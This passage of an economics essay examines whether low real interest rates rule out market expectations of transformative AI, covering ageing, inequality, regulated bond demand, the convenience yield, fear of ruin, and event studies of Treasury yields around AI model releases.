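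Economists disagree more about the future. Benzell and colleagues expect returns to keep falling until 2100, whereas Adrien Auclert and co-authors, in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (2025), conclude that they will be higher in 2100 than today. Government borrowing probably explains part of the difference. Ageing makes pensions and health care more expensive, and if governments borrow to pay for them, the new debt absorbs some of the extra savings. In Benzell's model, each region's debt stays constant relative to output and taxes rise instead.

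A reduction in interest rates of 1.25 to 1.5 percentage points is enough to hide the effect of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, but not the effect of Cotra's probabilities.

It is less clear that ageing is hiding any expectation of AGI. Without AI, the post's model overestimates the market rate at the end of 2022 by 1.2 points. A missing demographic effect of 1.25 points would explain that gap and leave the market rate about where it would be if investors gave AI no weight. For investors to have believed in a 20% chance by 2043, other forces would have to lower the rate by roughly another point. This calculation is only suggestive, because it relies on the level of rates in the post's model, which its authors don't trust. But it means that critics can't conclude from ageing alone that the market might believe in AGI.

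Ageing is also too slow to hide a sudden change in beliefs. An effect of 1.25 points over 35 years averages less than 0.04 points a year. The US 30-year real yield rose by just over three points between the start of 2022 and March 2026, while the population kept ageing.

Ageing mostly doesn't depend on what investors think about AI, so it can hide an AI effect on interest rates but not cancel it. The exception would be if people expected AI to lengthen their lives. A commenter on the post quoted a joke by the investor Peter Thiel that anyone who doesn't believe in much longer lives isn't saving enough for retirement. People might well save more if AI brought longer lives but only modest growth. If growth were 30% a year, they would have little need to save more, as long as they shared in it.

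### If the gains go to the rich

The hedge fund trader who raised the point about the Fed also argued that AI wealth would probably go to a small group. Rich people save most of any extra money they receive, so on this argument their savings would push interest rates down.

Good historical evidence supports the trader's premise. In *What Explains the Decline in r*?* (2021), Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi compared US households in the same generation and found that those with high incomes save a much larger share of their income. They concluded that rising income inequality did more than ageing to lower the neutral rate.

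Chow and colleagues accept that inequality would dampen the effect of AI on rates, but think critics overrate it. They argue that asset prices reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth. If a small elite expects to become extremely rich, they will want to spend some of that money early, and their preferences will largely determine the interest rate. Chow and colleagues also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Trammell was not convinced by this second argument, and thought some investors might reasonably fear being left poor while AI enriched a handful of people.

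The first reply depends on who is rich before AI arrives. If the eventual winners already own much of the world's wealth, they can sell bonds or borrow now, which raises rates. If they are founders of small companies, or nobody knows who they will be, then most of the people who set today's bond prices don't expect to win and have no reason to save less. The reply also depends on why rich people save. A billionaire who already has more money than they can spend won't consume much more in anticipation of another hundred billion. The argument that expecting to be richer makes people save less works best for people who are well off but still care about their own spending, and worst for the very richest, whom the trader seems to have in mind.

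Automation can also shift income away from savers. In some simple models that Benzell and colleagues discuss, it lowers the wages of young people, who save part of their income, and raises the returns of retired people, who spend theirs. Total saving then falls. This effect is small in their own simulation, but it works in the opposite direction from the trader's.

Extra saving by people who hope to benefit from AI need not lower interest rates either. Rates rise in Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), although Maresca's 2026 model has AI pushing the safe rate close to zero. In the 2025 model, AI takes over human work, and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. When shares are proportional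 to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the AI exists, compared with about 3% without this competition.

Households in this model save more, which lowers the return that capital earns in production. They accept the lower return because capital also gives them a claim on future income from AI. A loan pays only interest, so borrowers have to offer much more than 3% to attract people who could instead buy capital and gain a larger share of the AI economy.

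The result therefore depends on loans not giving the lender the same claim. This is questionable for government bonds, which investors can quickly exchange for shares. If bonds counted as much as capital in the competition, investors would accept a low yield on them too, and the extra saving would lower bond yields along with the return on capital.

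## Demand for safe bonds

Some investors buy government bonds whatever they think about growth, because regulations push them to. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* argued that such obligations can keep yields well below zero for long periods, even when the market expects the economy to grow. In a separate reply, the user lexande guessed that most government bonds belong to institutions that effectively have to hold them or that care oddly little about the low return, and gave bank capital requirements and pension fund regulations as examples.

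### Buyers who have to hold government bonds

Bank capital rules favour government bonds but don't require banks to buy them. Under the international Basel rules, a bank has to fund part of each risky loan with its shareholders' money. Axios' *The hidden risk on bank balance sheets* (2023) points out that government bonds have a risk weight of zero, so these rules let a bank hold any amount of them without such funding. A separate Basel rule on total borrowing does count them. Liquidity rules brought in after the 2008 crisis require banks to keep enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Ramaswamy and Turner (2018), in *A dangerous unknown*, wrote that new rules had led banks and other regulated institutions to hold more government bonds. But a bank can satisfy the liquidity rules with three-month Treasury bills or deposits at the central bank, so those rules do little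 to explain a low 30-year yield.

Pension funds owe money decades from now. Suppose a fund has promised to pay £100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. To be sure of paying, it needs £55 of inflation-linked bonds today if the real yield is 2%, and £74 if it is 1%. When yields fall, a fund that has not yet covered its promises therefore has to spend more on bonds, while most investors would look for higher returns elsewhere.

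Robin Greenwood and Dimitri Vayanos described a case of demand for safe bonds lowering yields in *Price Pressure in the Government Bond Market* (2010). After the UK tightened its pension funding rules in 2004, pension funds bought large amounts of long-dated and inflation-linked government bonds. In January 2006 the real yield on a 50-year bond fell below 0.5%, while the economy was growing steadily. The UK's real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021 was about two percentage points below the US 30-year real yield a few months later. Expectations about AI should affect both countries similarly, so most of that gap probably has other causes, and pension fund demand is an obvious candidate.

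The people who run these funds also have little reason to act on a belief about AI. lexande pointed out that a manager who sells the fund's long-term bonds because they expect AGI gains almost nothing personally. Another user thought it would be "borderline illegal" for a pension fund to ignore the payments it owes after 2045 on the grounds that the world will probably have ended.

Yields can still rise when other investors change their minds, because buyers who are required to hold bonds own only part of the debt and investors who are free to choose must hold the rest. If those free investors came to expect 30% growth and tried to sell, buyers who need a fixed quantity of bonds would not take the extra ones, so the price would have to fall until the free investors were content to keep them. Pension funds might add to the rise in yields, because they need fewer bonds when yields are higher.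 Something similar happened in September 2022, when UK yields jumped and many pension funds had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash on investments they had made with borrowed money. The Bank of England had to buy bonds in response.

The exception is a market where buyers who are required to hold the bonds own nearly all of them. Other investors then have nothing to sell, and can only push yields up by borrowing bonds, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Borrowing can be expensive. One of the bets suggested in the post by Chow and colleagues is against a fund of long-dated inflation-linked Treasury bonds, and one user in the discussion put the borrowing fee for that fund at 7% a year. The same user thought that betting against ordinary long-term Treasury bonds was reasonably affordable.

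The commenter who raised the regulatory point also conceded that, even with this effect, the market clearly did not expect the economy to double or vanish within five to ten years. The commenter doubted only that yields carry any information about what happens 30 years out.

### The convenience yield

Investors with a free choice also accept a lower return on Treasury bonds than on other bonds, because they can sell Treasuries in minutes, borrow against them and count on them in a crisis. The return they give up for this is the convenience yield. Economists usually measure it by comparing Treasury bonds with highly rated corporate bonds of the same maturity. If the Treasury bond yields 4% and the corporate bond 4.8%, and defaults will probably cost the corporate bondholder 0.1 points a year, the convenience yield is up to 0.7 points. Some of that may instead be compensation for the risk that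 defaults turn out worse than expected.

To separate the two, *The Aggregate Demand for Treasury Debt* (Arvind Krishnamurthy and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, 2012) examines how the gap changed with the amount of government debt. If investors value something special about Treasury bonds, they should pay more for it when the bonds are scarce. The gap was indeed wider when debt was low relative to the economy. The paper estimates that convenience lowered Treasury yields by an average of 0.73 percentage points between 1926 and 2008. *Safety, Liquidity, and the Natural Rate of Interest* (Marco Del Negro and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a rising convenience yield was the main reason US real rates had fallen since the late 1990s, accounting for roughly a percentage point of the decline.

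Like the effect of ageing, that is enough to hide a 20% chance of AGI by 2043, but not Cotra's probabilities.

The convenience yield seems to have shrunk since then, especially on long bonds. *The U.S. Treasury Premium* (Wenxin Du, Joanne Im and Jesse Schreger, 2018) compared US government bonds with those of other rich countries, after removing the effect of exchange rates. It found that five-year Treasury bonds had a convenience advantage of about 0.2 percentage points before the 2008 crisis and none after it. Interest rate swaps also suggest a decline. In a 30-year swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the overnight rate as it changes. Users discussing the post in January 2023 put the fixed rate at about 2.9% and the 30-year Treasury yield at about 3.5%. If investors were paying extra for the convenience of a 30-year Treasury bond, its yield should have been lower than the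 swap rate.

The post also relies on inflation-linked bonds, which are harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds. Matthias Fleckenstein, Francis Longstaff and Hanno Lustig found in *The TIPS–Treasury Bond Puzzle* (2014) that ordinary Treasury bonds yielded about half a percentage point less on average than inflation-linked ones (TIPS) whose payments had been matched to theirs using inflation swaps. The real rates used in the argument therefore leave out much of the convenience yield.

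If the convenience of Treasury bonds is hiding an AI effect, the effect should still appear in the yields of assets without that convenience. At the end of 2022, the highest-rated long-term US corporate bonds yielded roughly 4.5%. Subtracting the 2.4% inflation implied by bond prices leaves a real yield of a little over 2%, which includes compensation for default. That is too low to contain a large AI effect.

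### When AI makes people want safety

A harder case for the post is one in which investors want safe bonds because of what they expect from AI itself.

Trammell argued in the comments on *AGI and the EMH* that low rates are compatible with a belief that growth "could well be very fast or very slow". The value of an extra dollar can't fall below zero however rich someone becomes, but it can rise without limit as they become poorer. A safe bond pays the same whether growth is fast or slow, so investors value it mainly for what it pays if they end up poor. The post says that the real rate depends on expected growth, weighted towards outcomes in which money is scarce, but Trammell thought this obscured how far the weighted average can be from an ordinary one.

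Take a saver with logarithmic utility, for whom an extra dollar is worth half as much when consumption doubles, and who doesn't discount the future at all. The saver sees a 50% chance that consumption rises tenfold, a 45% chance that it stays the same and a 5% chance that it falls to a tenth. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar in that case gives

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1

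A bond that pays one dollar later is worth one dollar now, so the real rate is zero, even though consumption rises more than fivefold on average. Half of the bond's value comes from the 5% chance of ruin. If there were instead a 5% chance that consumption stayed the same, the bond would be worth 55 cents, which is a real rate of 2% a year over 30 years.

The result depends on the smoothing parameter σ, which is 1 here. If σ is 0.53, as the later academic draft estimates, the same beliefs give a real rate of about 0.9% a year, and the chance of ruin lowers the rate by about 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.

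In the post's own model with σ at 1, a 3.5% chance that consumption in 30 years is a tenth of today's would cancel the three-point rise in interest rates from Cotra's probabilities. A chance of just under 6% would cancel the 13-point rise from a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years. The chance needed is not much larger in the second case because good AI outcomes can at most make the bond worthless in those outcomes. Beyond that point, making AI more likely or growth faster adds nothing, and a small chance of ruin is enough to restore the bond's value.

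The ruin has to be one that people survive and after which the government still repays them. Extinction works in the opposite direction, since nobody is left to spend the money. If the US government repaid only half of what it owed after such a collapse, the 3.5% would have to be about 7%, and few governments would probably pay in full after a collapse that severe. Full repayment is easier to assume if the economy booms but the investor is ruined, for instance because AI does the investor's job and other people own the AI. One commenter passed on a friend's warning that if human labour becomes worthless, people will have only the capital they happen to own and will not want to owe money to anyone. Another thought that fears of lost jobs, disrupted industries and war might dominate the next ten years, in which case people would save more and borrow less.

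It is hard to know whether people save more when they fear catastrophe. The post mentions a few papers that found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, but it describes this research as severely limited. Nuclear war is also a poor test, because the people who feared it may have expected to die.

Halperin conceded the main point, replying that the level of real rates was consistent with the market giving some probability to transformative AI and some, possibly smaller, probability to "a second dark age". But he found a dark age unlikely and asked what scenario would lead to one. Another user answered that William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gives long-term stagnation a 35% chance, while the forecasting group Samotsvety gives it 5%. But stagnation would add much less to the value of a bond than an economy shrinking by nine tenths.

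Trammell and the post differ on how much a chance of stagnation reduces the expected rise in interest rates. Trammell described the post's robustness check, which includes a 20% chance of stagnation, as enough to "mostly offset" the rise under Cotra's probabilities. On the post's figures, it offsets only about a third of the rise, so the post is right about the size of the offset.

Even that third probably has little to do with slow growth itself. At 1.8% a year, consumption rises by about 70% over 30 years. A 20% chance that it doesn't rise at all makes a bond about 14% more valuable, which lowers its yield by less than half a percentage point. The rest of the reduction seems to come from the model's assumption that a stagnating economy grows at zero "from thereon" and so never gets transformative AI. The check therefore works partly by making AI less likely. It is also a weak test of Trammell's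 argument, which was about outcomes worse than stagnation. He said himself that the post had left out negative growth, and that even a small chance of it should fully offset the rise.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Trammell suggested two ways to tell whether investors hold such beliefs. If they do, the extra return on shares over bonds should rise, because investors would pay more for the insurance that bonds provide. He thought it had risen weakly. Researchers could also look at how markets react to news about AI.

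Andrews and Farboodi did the second in their study of model releases in 2023 and 2024. An early version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), uses 15 releases, covering the main models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It compares yields 15 trading days before each release with yields up to 15 trading days after. Long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. The fall began about seven trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since some outside experts get early access to new models.

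To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same two years and measured the change in yields around them. Only about 2% to 3% of the random sets showed an average change in 10-, 20- or 30-year Treasury yields as extreme as the one around the real dates. With a window of five days on either side, the result was no longer statistically significant. Yields moved no further than usual around the releases, but they moved down more consistently. This surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected large moves in both directions.

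Treasury and corporate bond yields both fell after AI news. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. If the news had made investors want the special safety of Treasury bonds, Treasury yields should have fallen relative to corporate ones, but the gap between them showed no significant change. This is fairly good evidence against a rush into Treasury bonds in particular, though it doesn't rule out people saving more in general, which could lower all these yields together.

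Andrews and Farboodi test for that second possibility by comparing maturities. In their model, investors are unsure how fast AI will make the economy grow for the indefinite future. Errors in the growth rate compound, so this uncertainty matters more for payments further away. If it had increased, the yields investors could lock in for later years should have fallen by more than those for nearer years, but they fell by about as much. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty about growth doesn't explain the fall and may even have decreased slightly, although their estimate is imprecise. They attribute the fall to lower expected growth, to a lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or to both. With σ at 1, the average release would have reduced expected growth by 0.13 points a year.

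Fear of a bad outcome remains a possible explanation, because that test covers only uncertainty about a permanent growth rate. A small yearly chance of disaster is enough for Trammell's argument, and a slightly higher chance every year would lower the yields for near and distant years by roughly the same amount, which matches the data. With σ at 1, an extra 0.015% chance each year (about one in 7,000) that consumption drops to a tenth of its level would produce the average fall.

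A later study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), complicates every explanation, including this one. Björkegren noted that nearly all the models in the original sample were closed, meaning their developers keep the internals secret. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the sample to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. Over the same 15-day windows, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero.

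The difference doesn't seem to come from what the models can do. Björkegren found no meaningful link between the yield changes and a model's performance or its distance from the best model available, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive shifted similarly around both kinds of release. Whether an open model was Chinese didn't matter either. If closed releases make investors buy bonds out of fear, open releases would have to reassure them, even though critics of open models warn that users can remove their safeguards. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, may also have risen around open releases relative to closed ones. That would mean fear was higher when yields rose, whereas a flight to safety should lower yields, but Björkegren considers these results too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

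He also calculates that if each closed release lowered yields as much as the original estimates imply, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 points. That would be enough to cancel half of the rise from Cotra's probabilities. The pooled result suggests that the true total is much smaller, and perhaps zero. Investors may still have changed their minds between releases, and the dates may coincide with other news, but so far these studies give little evidence that demand for safety has been cancelling a large AI effect.
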